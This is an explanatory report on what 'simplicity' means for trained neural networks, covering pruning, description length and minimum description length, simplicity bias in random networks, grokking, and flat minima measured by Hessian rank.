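# Definitions of Simplicity for Trained Neural Networks, and What Pruning and Minimal Features Tell Us About Them

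## What is being called simple: functions, weights and pruned networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts them until the network gives roughly the right outputs on a set of examples. Usually many other settings of the weights would have fitted those examples just as well, and researchers often say that training ends at a "simple" one. They may mean that the function the network computes is simple, or that the weights themselves are. A popular test of the claim is to delete weights and see how many can be removed before the network's outputs get worse.

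A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. A very common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear transformation. From here on, "weights" includes biases.

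The training loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch. In this report, a *solution* is a particular setting of the weights at which the training loss is low.

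Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often far more. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), infinitely many such networks usually fit the training data exactly, and many of them predict wrongly on new data. The same happens when a polynomial with more coefficients than data points is fitted to a few points on a straight line. Infinitely many curves pass through every point, and most of them swing about in between. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that the straight line scores best among the perfect fits. The model can still use the wilder curves when a straight line does not fit the data.

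In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, and the training set contained 64 of them. The other 64 can be labelled in any way without contradicting the training data, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit it. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the unseen combinations. The trained networks did much better than that when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. Since all 2^64 functions fit the training data equally well, the architecture or the training method must make simple functions more likely. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

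Standard image classifiers can express functions that fit their training data but do poorly on new images. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recount the evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2017), who trained such classifiers on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels, so training on real data tends to miss the functions that generalize poorly, even though the architecture can express them.

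### Four things that can be simple

There are really two surpluses here. Many functions fit the same data, and many settings of the weights give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, keep them apart with a definition. If Θ is the set of possible weight settings and F the set of functions the network can express, the parameter–function map is the rule

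M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ

which assigns to each setting θ the function f_θ that the network then computes. It is easy to see that many settings can land on one function. Double all the weights going into a ReLU neuron, halve the weights going out, and no output changes. Swapping two neurons in a layer, connections and all, changes nothing either.

A network's **function** is its table of inputs and outputs, regardless of how the weights produce it. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded which function each draw produced. The functions that appeared often all had output tables that compress well, which means they have a short description length, the measure covered in the next section. They also measured simplicity by the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and by how sensitive the output is to changes in the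 input. These measures correlated but differed in which regularities they captured, so calling a function simple still requires choosing a measure.

The **weights** can themselves be simple, for instance by being few or small. This is a different property from the simplicity of the function. Doubling some of the rescaled neuron's weights and halving others generally changes the sum of their squares but does not change the function.

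Simplicity can also refer to the region around a solution, measured by how far the weights can move before the loss rises. Some researchers call a solution simple if its weights can move far, because it then takes less precision to write down.

A network's **mechanism**, the steps by which it gets from input to output, can also be called simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) compared two small language models with about the same loss on Python code. One was dense, and the other had most of its weights set to exactly zero. For each of 20 hand-made tasks, they cut both models down to the smallest circuit, meaning the part of the network that suffices for the task when the rest is switched off. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Its circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has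 12 nodes and 9 connections. Loss alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the circuits a network uses.

Classical machine learning theory applies simplicity to the whole class of functions that a learning method could return, rather than to a single function, its weights or a pruned network. It calls the class simple when it has low capacity, which roughly means little flexibility to fit arbitrary data. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that this is very different from the simplicity of an individual solution. The family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter but infinite capacity, while a small class made up entirely of complicated functions has low capacity. Theorems link low capacity to a small gap between training error and error on new data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of individual models. Wilson thinks that older bounds,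 which give a well-fitting model a better guarantee if it compresses into a small file, are comparable. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this kind are tight only if the models that fit the data also have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the data. The objection seems right at least in that finding a simple solution through training does not by itself explain why the solution works on new inputs.

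### How pruning works

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually to save memory and computation. *Neural Net Sparsity*, an annotated bibliography, groups it with storing weights at lower precision and training a small network to imitate a large one, since all three exploit the fact that networks have far more weights than their tasks need. Pruning is relevant to simplicity because if 90% of the weights can be removed without changing the loss, perhaps the solution only ever used the other 10%.

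Pruning begins by ranking the weights. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero first. Random pruning ignores the weights' values and typically damages the network sooner. Other methods estimate how much the loss would change if a given weight were removed. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) finds no rigid boundary between the criteria. The result is a mask, a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. Multiplying the weights by the mask, entry by entry, gives the sparse subnetwork.

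A mask can also be learned. Gao and colleagues train a number for each node of the network, and a step function turns the node on or off according to the number's sign. A step has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve during training, and minimise the task loss and the size of the circuit together. They freeze a removed node at its average activation over the training text, whereas plain pruning would set it to zero, so "switched off" here means "no longer responding to the input". They report that the method leaves in a few nodes that barely matter.

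After the cut comes the check on the loss. Whoever prunes has to fix a tolerance, the rise in loss that still counts as no harm. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, allow the training loss to rise by 10% of its original value, and they stop there, without retraining, because they want to know something about the network that training produced. Most engineers retrain the surviving weights to win back lost accuracy. That is sensible if the goal is a small working network, but the retrained weights are a new solution, and its size is only indirect evidence about the old one. (Winning tickets, which get a section of their own, involve resetting the surviving weights to early values before training them again.)

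The cutting can happen all at once or in rounds. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, define one-shot pruning as a single cycle of training, cutting and retraining. If the network has W weights and the target is to remove a fraction p, then p × W weights go in one step. Iterative pruning ranks, cuts and retrains repeatedly. It may remove the same number of weights each time, or the same percentage of those that remain; at 20% of the remainder per round, ten rounds leave about 11% of the original weights, since 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107. (Kuhn and colleagues call their procedure one-shot too, although it has no retraining step.)

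Janusz and colleagues compared pruning schedules, mostly on image classifiers, while holding the ranking criterion and the target fixed. One-shot pruning did better for modest cuts and iterative pruning for deep ones, and removing a percentage of what remained at each step generally worked better than removing a constant number. When pruning is used to measure a network, the number of weights that survive at a given loss can only be an upper limit on how many the network needs, because that number also depends on the schedule and the ranking.

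The result of pruning also depends on what one removes. Unstructured pruning deletes single weights, while structured pruning deletes whole neurons, channels, or attention heads (the components of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another). The two methods can differ greatly in how much they can remove. Suppose each of a layer's neurons has a thousand incoming weights and only ten of them matter. Unstructured pruning can remove 99% of those weights, but structured pruning may not be able to remove a single neuron. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) points out that structured pruning along the input side of a layer resembles selecting input features, which is one case where counting weights starts to resemble counting features.

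### Two identical inputs

The smallest model in which these definitions come apart has two weights:

f = w1·x1 + w2·x2

The correct output is x1, and in every training example x1 happens to equal x2. If x is their common value, the squared error on an example is (w1 + w2 − 1)²·x², which is zero whenever w1 + w2 = 1. The zero-loss solutions therefore form a line in the plane of possible weights. Two of them will come up repeatedly: A = (1, 0), which uses only the first input, and B = (0.5, 0.5), which averages the two.

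| Measure | A = (1, 0) | B = (0.5, 0.5) | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zero weights | 1 | 2 | A |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.5 | B |

Neither the data nor the loss determines which row to use, so we can't say whether A or B is "the simple solution" until we pick a definition. The measures are not arbitrary, though. The solution (2, −1) also has zero loss, but it does worse than A on all three rows and no better than B on any.

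Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that if two inputs are identical and the fitting method adds a strictly convex penalty, such as the sum of squared weights, the two weights are equal. If the penalty is the sum of absolute weights, any split of the total between the two inputs is equally good, provided neither share is negative. They considered this a defect. In their example of genes that act in the same biological pathway, a method that arbitrarily keeps one gene and drops the others hides the grouping a biologist wants to see. Yet they also prefer simpler models for interpretation, and criticize the sum-of-squares penalty because it never drops an input.

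The solution that gradient descent reaches here depends on the starting weights. Because the two inputs are the same, the loss has the same slope for both weights, so every step moves w1 and w2 by equal amounts and their difference never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at B, and training that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3). Only a start with w1 − w2 = 1 leads to A. The example illustrates a result that Sterkenburg and colleagues cite from Zhang and colleagues, that in linear regression with at least as many inputs as examples, stochastic gradient descent picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. As the example shows, starting at zero matters for this result. Training then finds the simplest solution as measured by the sum of squared weights, but not as measured by the number of non-zero weights.

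Kuhn and colleagues observe that parameter counts and weight norms grow with the size of the network, while larger networks tend to make fewer errors on new data. Using either measure to predict these errors therefore ranks networks in the wrong order.

The choice of definition matters when the two inputs differ. On the input (3, 1), A outputs 3 and B outputs 2. If only the first input matters and the second merely matched it in the training data, A is right. If both are noisy readings of one quantity, B may well be the better predictor. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute and how, care about this choice because they hope that a simple solution will be easier to understand and will behave more predictably on new data. Gao and colleagues caution that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, but one of their results partly supports this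 hope. They traced how one of their models decides whether to close a nested list in Python code, and found that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model fail. The model did fail on long lists, even before any pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability.

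## Simplicity as a short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops. If U is a fixed programming language and ℓ(p) is the length of a program p, then

K_U(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million ones has very low Kolmogorov complexity (K), because the short program "print 1 a million times" produces it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself would print it. The exact value depends on the programming language. No algorithm can compute K in general, but a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so their combined length is an upper limit on K.

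The definition fits a network's function well when the inputs are discrete. With seven yes-or-no inputs, the output table is a string of 128 bits, which has a Kolmogorov complexity. The weights need rounding first because, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out, no program that stops can print a real number with infinite precision. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can work out the function, so the function can't be much more complex than the weights, but it can be far simpler. For example, a neuron with no outgoing connections may have a thousand random incoming weights, which take thousands of bits to write down and have no effect on any output. The region around a solution and the network's mechanism have no Kolmogorov complexity until someone decides how to write them as strings.

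A two-part code describes something else, namely the training data. The sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, write the total length as

L(x) = ℓ(μ) − log2 μ(x)

where μ is the model, ℓ(μ) is the number of bits needed to describe it, and μ(x) is the probability it gives to the data x. The second term is there because an efficient code spends −log2 p bits on an outcome of probability p: one bit if the model thought the outcome had a chance of 1/2, ten bits if it thought 1/1024. Added up over the training examples, this is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers and language models minimise in training. Ordinary training therefore shortens the second part of the message and ignores the first.

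The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimises the total length of a two-part message, in which the first part describes the model and the second describes the data given the model. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, an extra bit of model is worth adding if it saves more than one bit of data. A lookup table that memorises the data saves nothing overall, because the bits move from the second part of the message to the first. For a neural network, the first part is usually a description of the weights. The LLC leads to a version in which each weight is described only as precisely as the loss requires. Some researchers also use description length to predict which features a network will learn.

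### Short programs and large networks

A function with a short program may still need an enormous network. Turing machines with nine internal states are idealised computers with very few rules, but some of them run for an extremely long time before stopping. Let B be the longest running time among those that stop. A program of a few lines can compute x + B for any input x by simulating the machine that runs for B steps, counting its steps and adding the count to x. Nobody knows which machine this is, but the definition of K only requires that the program exists. A feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, would have to produce x + B with a fixed set of neurons. B has more binary digits than the observable universe has atoms, so a network with one output neuron per digit would need more neurons than there are atoms.

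More ordinary functions have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a program repeats one step a thousand times, a feed-forward network needs a thousand copies of that step, each with its own weights, unless there is a shortcut. The network would have many weights, even though they could be described briefly by giving the weights for one copy and an instruction to repeat them.

### Counting weights instead of bits

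Nobody can compute the shortest description, so researchers usually use sparsity as a stand-in. Barth and von Petersenn argue for this choice as follows. The most compact way to encode a set of weights is to use a probability distribution that gives likely weights short codes. But the receiver needs this distribution to decode the weights, so the description must include it too, perhaps encoded with another distribution, and so on. The regress ends at a distribution that needs no description, such as one in which every value on a finite grid is equally likely. Every weight then takes the same number of bits, so the description length is proportional to the number of weights. If weights equal to zero take no bits, it is proportional to the number of non-zero weights.

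However, the receiver also has to know which weights are zero. Suppose pruning keeps 10,000 of a network's 1,000,000 weights and each weight takes 8 bits. The values cost 80,000 bits. There are C(1,000,000, 10,000) ways to choose the positions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, so naming one of them takes

log2 C(1,000,000, 10,000) ≈ 80,800 bits

The pruned network takes about 161,000 bits to describe, compared with 8,000,000 for the dense network. Its description is about 50 times shorter, even though it has 100 times fewer weights, because about half of the bits encode the mask.

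The mask's share grows as the network gets sparser:

| Weights kept, of 1,000,000 | Bits for positions | Bits for values | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 469,000 | 800,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 80,800 | 80,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 11,400 | 8,000 | 59% |

These figures assume that the surviving weights are scattered without any pattern. Suppose instead that the million weights belong to 1,000 neurons with 1,000 incoming weights each, and that structured pruning keeps 10 whole neurons. Again 10,000 weights survive, but specifying which neurons they belong to takes only 78 bits. The two pruned networks are equally simple by weight count, although the description of the one with scattered weights is nearly twice as long.

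In the two-input example, the same code gives solution A = (1, 0) a shorter description than B = (0.5, 0.5). A needs 8 bits for its one non-zero weight and 1 bit to indicate which input has it, for a total of 9. B needs 16 bits because it has two non-zero weights. Both also need a bit or two for the number of non-zero weights.

Barth and von Petersenn made the count part of training by adding to the loss a penalty for every non-zero weight. Gradient descent can't minimise this penalty directly, because moving a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change the count, so they used substitutes. One is the sum of 1 − e^(−β|w|) over all weights w, where β is a constant. Each term is close to 0 for a weight near zero and close to 1 for a large weight. With this substitute, they reduced the image classifier VGG-16 to 1/82 of its weights on the CIFAR image collection, and its accuracy rose by 0.89 percentage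 points. On the larger ImageNet collection, they reduced the classifier ResNet-50 to an eighth of its weights, and its accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

They also measured whole two-part codes, adding the size of the stored model to the size of the text compressed with its help. They trained a language model with 308 million weights on 300 MB of Wikipedia text. Without a penalty, the total was 1,270 MB, about four times the size of the original text, because the model alone takes up about 1.2 GB. With the penalty, the total was 61 MB. An ordinary file compressor, zstd, reduced the text to 195 MB. But an unpenalised model with only 4 million weights gave a total of 70 MB, so choosing a model of the right size gives most of the saving without any pruning.

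Barth and von Petersenn also compared description length with performance on new data. They generated noisy data from a small network and trained a larger one on it, with penalties of different strengths. When there were few examples, shrinking the model greatly reduced its test loss up to a point, then increased it. The model with the lowest test loss was slightly larger than the one with the shortest total description. They acknowledge that counting weights misses structured sparsity, symmetries and other patterns among the weights.

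### Penalising the bits themselves

Counting weights can also make a network look far simpler than it is. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, note that a single weight could in principle hold an entire body of text in its digits. Penalties on the size of weights don't prevent this, since a small number can have as many digits as a large one.

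Their alternative is to count the actual bits. They write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1 takes few bits because it is 1/10, whereas 0.02234 is smaller but takes more bits because it is 1117/50,000. They also encode the number of neurons, their types and their connections. In the two-input example, A is shorter than B in this code too, because 1/1 and 0/1 have smaller denominators than 1/2 and 1/2. Training that starts from arbitrary weights will usually reach neither A nor B, and its solution will need long fractions.

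Abudy and colleagues tested the idea on six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One contains strings of a's followed by equally many b's, and another contains strings of well-matched parentheses. The network reads a string and predicts each next symbol. For each language, they added a "golden" network, which predicts with exactly the right probabilities, to a population of networks. They then ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the networks that score better. The score was the training loss plus one of three penalties: description length, the sum of absolute weights (L1) or the sum of squared weights (L2). A fourth version had no penalty but capped description length at three times the golden network's. If a penalty is right, the search should keep the golden network or find one as good.

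The table gives the test loss of the network that each search selected, as a percentage above the theoretical optimum:

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal number | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
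| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Description length was the best penalty on every language. For nested additions, it also reduced the golden network, which Abudy and colleagues had built by hand, from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy. The pattern held when the search could change only the weights, although the differences between the penalties almost disappeared on the first two languages.

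The size of these gaps warrants caution. Many of the L1 and L2 networks gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur, which makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with 10^−10. A different replacement would have given different percentages. Minimizing description length also didn't always preserve a perfect network. For parentheses and brackets, it replaced a golden network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits that predicts slightly worse.

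The larger problem is that gradient descent can't use this penalty. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), an earlier study from the same line of research, plots the penalties around an optimal network. L1 and L2 form smooth surfaces, but description length changes abruptly because neighbouring numbers can have fractions of very different lengths. When Abudy and colleagues trained golden networks with gradient descent, they could therefore only compare L1, L2 and no penalty. The networks drifted away from the golden solution in all three cases. Training without a penalty gave the best results, at most 1.0% above the optimum, so L1 and L2 may have been too strong at the single setting tested. These experiments support description length as a criterion for choosing between small networks, but they don't show whether ordinary training finds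 networks that satisfy it.

### Compressing a network as it learns

DeMoss and colleagues measured the description length of networks during ordinary gradient training. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too. Their networks were small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each operation has 113² = 12,769 equations, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of them.

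Running a file compressor on the weights hardly works. The weights still contain random digits from their starting values and from the training process, and random digits don't compress. With the standard compressor bzip2, file size stayed almost flat throughout training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore allow some damage, as with a JPEG image. They look for simpler weights θ̂ that satisfy

|loss(θ) − loss(θ̂)| < ε

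where θ are the trained weights and ε is the tolerance. Pruning relies on a tolerance in the same way, but here the simplification consists of two other operations.

One operation replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation. An m × n matrix normally takes mn numbers to write down, but at rank k it takes only k(m + n). A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Such a matrix may have no zeros or even small entries, so pruning might remove little. Its count of non-zero weights is then high even though it takes few bits to describe, the reverse of the problem with the weight that has a whole text in its digits. The other operation rounds the remaining numbers to a grid. An automatic search tries different ranks and grid spacings, compresses each acceptable result with bzip2, and keeps the smallest file. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with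 naive compression.

By this measure, complexity rose while the networks memorised the training equations and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation (a penalty or added noise that restrains the weights) stayed at high complexity and never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at several tolerances, which matters because the main one, ε = 1, is generous. With the usual natural logarithm, a rise in loss from about 0 to 1 lowers the probability of the right answer from nearly 100% to a typical 37%.

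The result depends more on the method of compression. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the fall was no longer visible for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The lowest complexities came from networks trained with a penalty that DeMoss and colleagues designed to reduce rank. Their compressor exploits low rank, so these low values partly reflect the choice of compressor.

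DeMoss and colleagues also used their measurements in a theorem that limits the error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most the training error plus

√[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where K is the complexity of the model and n is the number of training examples. With some 2,550 training equations, the square root passes 1 once K reaches a few thousand bits, and a limit above 100% error is no limit. All their networks were above that point. The timing of the fall suggests that generalizing solutions are simpler than memorising ones, but the measured complexity is too high for the theorem to explain why they generalize.

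### Random weights already favour simple functions

Grokking depended on regularisation, but part of the preference for short descriptions may exist before training begins. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks with random weights tended to produce compressible output tables. They measured compressibility with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as the 128-bit table is read from left to right. In samples of up to 10 billion weight settings, the r-th most common function had a probability roughly proportional to 1/r. If that holds for all 2^128 functions, the most common is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least common.

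The theoretical argument for such a bias comes from coding. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights give the function f. An efficient code assigns f a codeword of about −log2 P(f) bits. A program that contains this codeword and a description of the network can run through all weight settings, reconstruct the code and print f. So K(f) ≤ −log2 P(f) + c, where c covers the description of the network, and therefore

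P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version of the bound with a complexity that can be measured, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b). Here K̃ is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, such as Lempel–Ziv complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The inequality implies that common functions are simple, but the converse doesn't follow. The inequality would also hold for a network that can only compute constants, or for one with no bias at all. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have probability 2^−128, which is within the limit because no 128-bit table has a complexity much above 128. A commenter on the forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* calls the bound "not very interesting" because it merely counts the length of an obvious program. The post's author agrees about the proof but replies that the bound often seems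 fairly tight in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that the argument doesn't prove that any map is biased.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues show that the preference for simple functions weakens with depth if a network uses tanh instead of ReLU and its random weights vary widely enough. In the limit of infinite depth, all functions become equally likely. Showing that a given network has a simplicity bias therefore requires sampling the functions it computes with random weights.

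Lempel–Ziv complexity is a rough measure of description length. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) warns that common compressors detect only statistical regularities such as repetition, and that they fail on short strings. A table of 128 bits is a short string, so the second warning applies to it. On yes-or-no inputs, Lempel–Ziv complexity correlates with formula size and sensitivity to input changes, but Mingard and colleagues know of no such comparison for popular image datasets.

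Trained networks are also not random, but Mingard and colleagues cite experiments in which stochastic gradient descent found each function about as often as one would by sampling random networks and keeping only those that fit the training data. They take the success of pruning as a further hint that trained networks compute simple functions.

### Where formula length and weight count coincide

This link between pruning and simple functions is exact in the two-layer networks studied in Mingard's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*. The networks take yes-or-no inputs, and their first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron checks one condition, such as "x1 and not x2". A weight of 1 means the input must be on, −1 means it must be off, and 0 means it doesn't matter. The bias is set to 1 minus the number of positive weights, so the neuron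 is active only if the whole condition holds. The second layer switches the output on if any neuron is active.

The weights of such a network encode a logical formula. For example, "exactly one of x1 and x2 is on" becomes "(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)". Inputs appear four times in the formula, and the network has four non-zero first-layer weights: (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Mingard proves that the length of the shortest formula of this kind for a function f, written K_DNF(f), equals the smallest possible sum of squared first-layer weights. Because every non-zero weight is 1 or −1, that sum is also the number of non-zero weights. In the earlier two-input example, B was possible only because a weight could be 0.5. With weights limited to −1, 0 and 1, the only solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalties no longer conflict.

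Weight decay in these networks penalizes formula length. It multiplies the probability that training ends at the function f by roughly e^(−λK_DNF(f)), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Mingard trained networks with seven inputs by a random search that accepts or rejects small changes, because weights with only three possible values have no gradient. With weight decay, the search found the shortest formula for whether an odd number of the first four inputs are on. That formula has eight conditions with four inputs each, so it uses 32 non-zero weights.

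The search failed on the same function extended to all seven inputs, with or without weight decay, and its accuracy on the unseen inputs got worse with more training examples. A one-line program can compute this function by adding up the inputs and checking whether the total is odd. In Mingard's networks, the general rule for k inputs needs k·2^(k−1) non-zero weights, which is 448 for k = 7. A deeper network could combine the inputs two at a time with only a few neurons per input, so even the smallest possible weight count depends on the architecture as well as the function.

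## Simplicity as freedom to change the weights

A weight takes fewer bits to write down if it can vary without raising the loss much. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If the loss stays acceptable whenever the weight is within 0.1 of its trained value, we only need to record which of 10 equal intervals it falls in, which takes about 3.3 bits. If it has to be within 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals and the weight takes about 10 bits.

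A solution is called a flat minimum if its weights can change a lot without much effect on the error, and a sharp minimum if they can't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), who defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings with roughly constant error. The weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so an argument from minimum description length suggests that flat minima should overfit less.

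Curvature gives a way to count the bits. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance u in some direction typically raises the loss by about ½·h·u², where h is the second derivative in that direction. With a tolerance of ε, the weights can move up to √(2ε/h), so the direction takes

½·log2(1/ε) + ½·log2(h) + constant

bits. A direction with h = 0 takes none, at least in this approximation. When ε is very small, the first term dominates, and it is the same for every curved direction. The number of curved directions then matters more than how curved they are.

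### Counting the curved directions

A network has many weights, so its second derivatives form a matrix, called the Hessian. The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. If the loss is the squared error, L = E[(f − y)²], where E is the average over the training examples, differentiating twice gives

Hessian = 2·E[∇f ∇fᵀ] + 2·E[(f − y)·∇²f]

Here ∇f is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂w, one for each weight, and ∇²f contains the second derivatives of the output. At zero loss, f equals y on every example, so the second term is zero.

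The curvature in a direction v = (v1, v2, …) is then

2·E[(v1·∂f/∂w1 + v2·∂f/∂w2 + …)²]

The loss is flat to second order in the direction v exactly when this combination of derivatives is zero on every training example, because an average of squares is zero only if every square is zero. So the rank of the Hessian is the largest number of derivatives ∂f/∂w that are linearly independent on the training examples.

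The model f = a + b·x + c·cos(x) has derivatives 1, x and cos(x) with respect to a, b and c. On varied inputs these are linearly independent, so the rank is 3. If every training input is a multiple of 2π, cos(x) is always 1, so raising a and lowering c by the same amount changes no output and the rank drops to 2.

In the two-input example, the derivatives are x1 and x2, which are identical on the training data. All four entries of the Hessian equal 2·E[x²], so its rank is 1. The Hessian doesn't depend on the weights, so it is the same at every solution, including A = (1, 0) and B = (0.5, 0.5).

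### Are these functions features?

In 2022, several posts on AI safety forums interpreted this result in terms of what a network has learned. They called each function ∂f/∂w a feature. The entries of the Hessian then measure how much pairs of features overlap on the training data. Its eigenvectors combine the features into new ones that don't overlap, and its eigenvalues, the curvatures in those directions, measure how large the new features are. On this reading, a minimum is broad and flat when the network has few independent features or small ones.

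The post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* finds the same rank by counting the training examples whose gradients ∇f are independent. If these gradients form the columns of a table, each row contains the derivatives for one weight. A table has as many independent rows as independent columns, so counting either gives the rank. Two inputs that produce identical activations in some layer have identical derivatives for all the weights after that layer, which makes dependence among the gradients more likely. The post concludes that networks that discard distinctions between inputs in early layers tend to have flat minima.

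The post's experiments gave little support to this idea. In networks with about 20 weights and 4 training examples, the dimension of the set of solutions poorly predicted which solution training would find. The author later wrote that the precise claim no longer seemed relevant to practical networks.

Critics first questioned whether these functions should be called "features." The functions look like features in the cosine example because that model is linear in its weights, so the derivatives don't depend on the weights. In a deep network, the derivative for an early weight also depends on how later layers process the signal. Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean something a network represents internally, and the 2022 posts contain no argument that the two meanings are the same.

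The critics' mathematical objections limit what the rank can show:

- A low rank doesn't guarantee a large set of solutions. If f = (w1² + w2²)·x and the correct output is always 0, both derivatives vanish at the only solution, (0, 0). The rank is 0, yet any movement raises the loss.
- The simple formula needs squared error. For other losses, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs enter between the two gradients and can change the rank.
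- The posts assume more weights than training outputs, but many networks have far more training data than weights. The author of *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* replied that the post was only about the first case.

One critic also pointed out that the derivation uses only a few lines of calculus that hold for almost any smooth function, so it would be surprising if we could learn much about neural networks from them without some fact about layers, activations or gradient descent. The author replied that the calculus was only groundwork, and that the substantial claim was about how ReLU networks discard information.

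*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* criticizes the Hessian for a different reason. The Hessian combines the derivatives ∂f/∂w with the derivatives of the loss, which mostly measure how far the outputs are from their targets. The post recommends studying ∂f/∂w directly, because that is where the useful information is. These derivatives also form the core of the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for modelling how networks generalize. The post notes that they too can miss things an interpretability researcher would want to count, such as a part of an attention layer that has saturated, so that small changes in its weights have no effect.

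### Rescaling a layer

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can change the curvature of the loss while leaving the function the same. For example, a network with one hidden neuron, f = w2·ReLU(w1·x), can be trained on positive inputs to output x. Its loss is E[x²]·(w1·w2 − 1)², so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly. The Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue at each solution, 2·E[x²]·(w1² + w2²), which is 4·E[x²] at the first and about 200·E[x²] at the second, making the second about 50 times sharper.

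Dinh and colleagues prove that this works for ReLU networks in general. Multiplying one layer's weights by a suitable positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α makes the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deep networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once.

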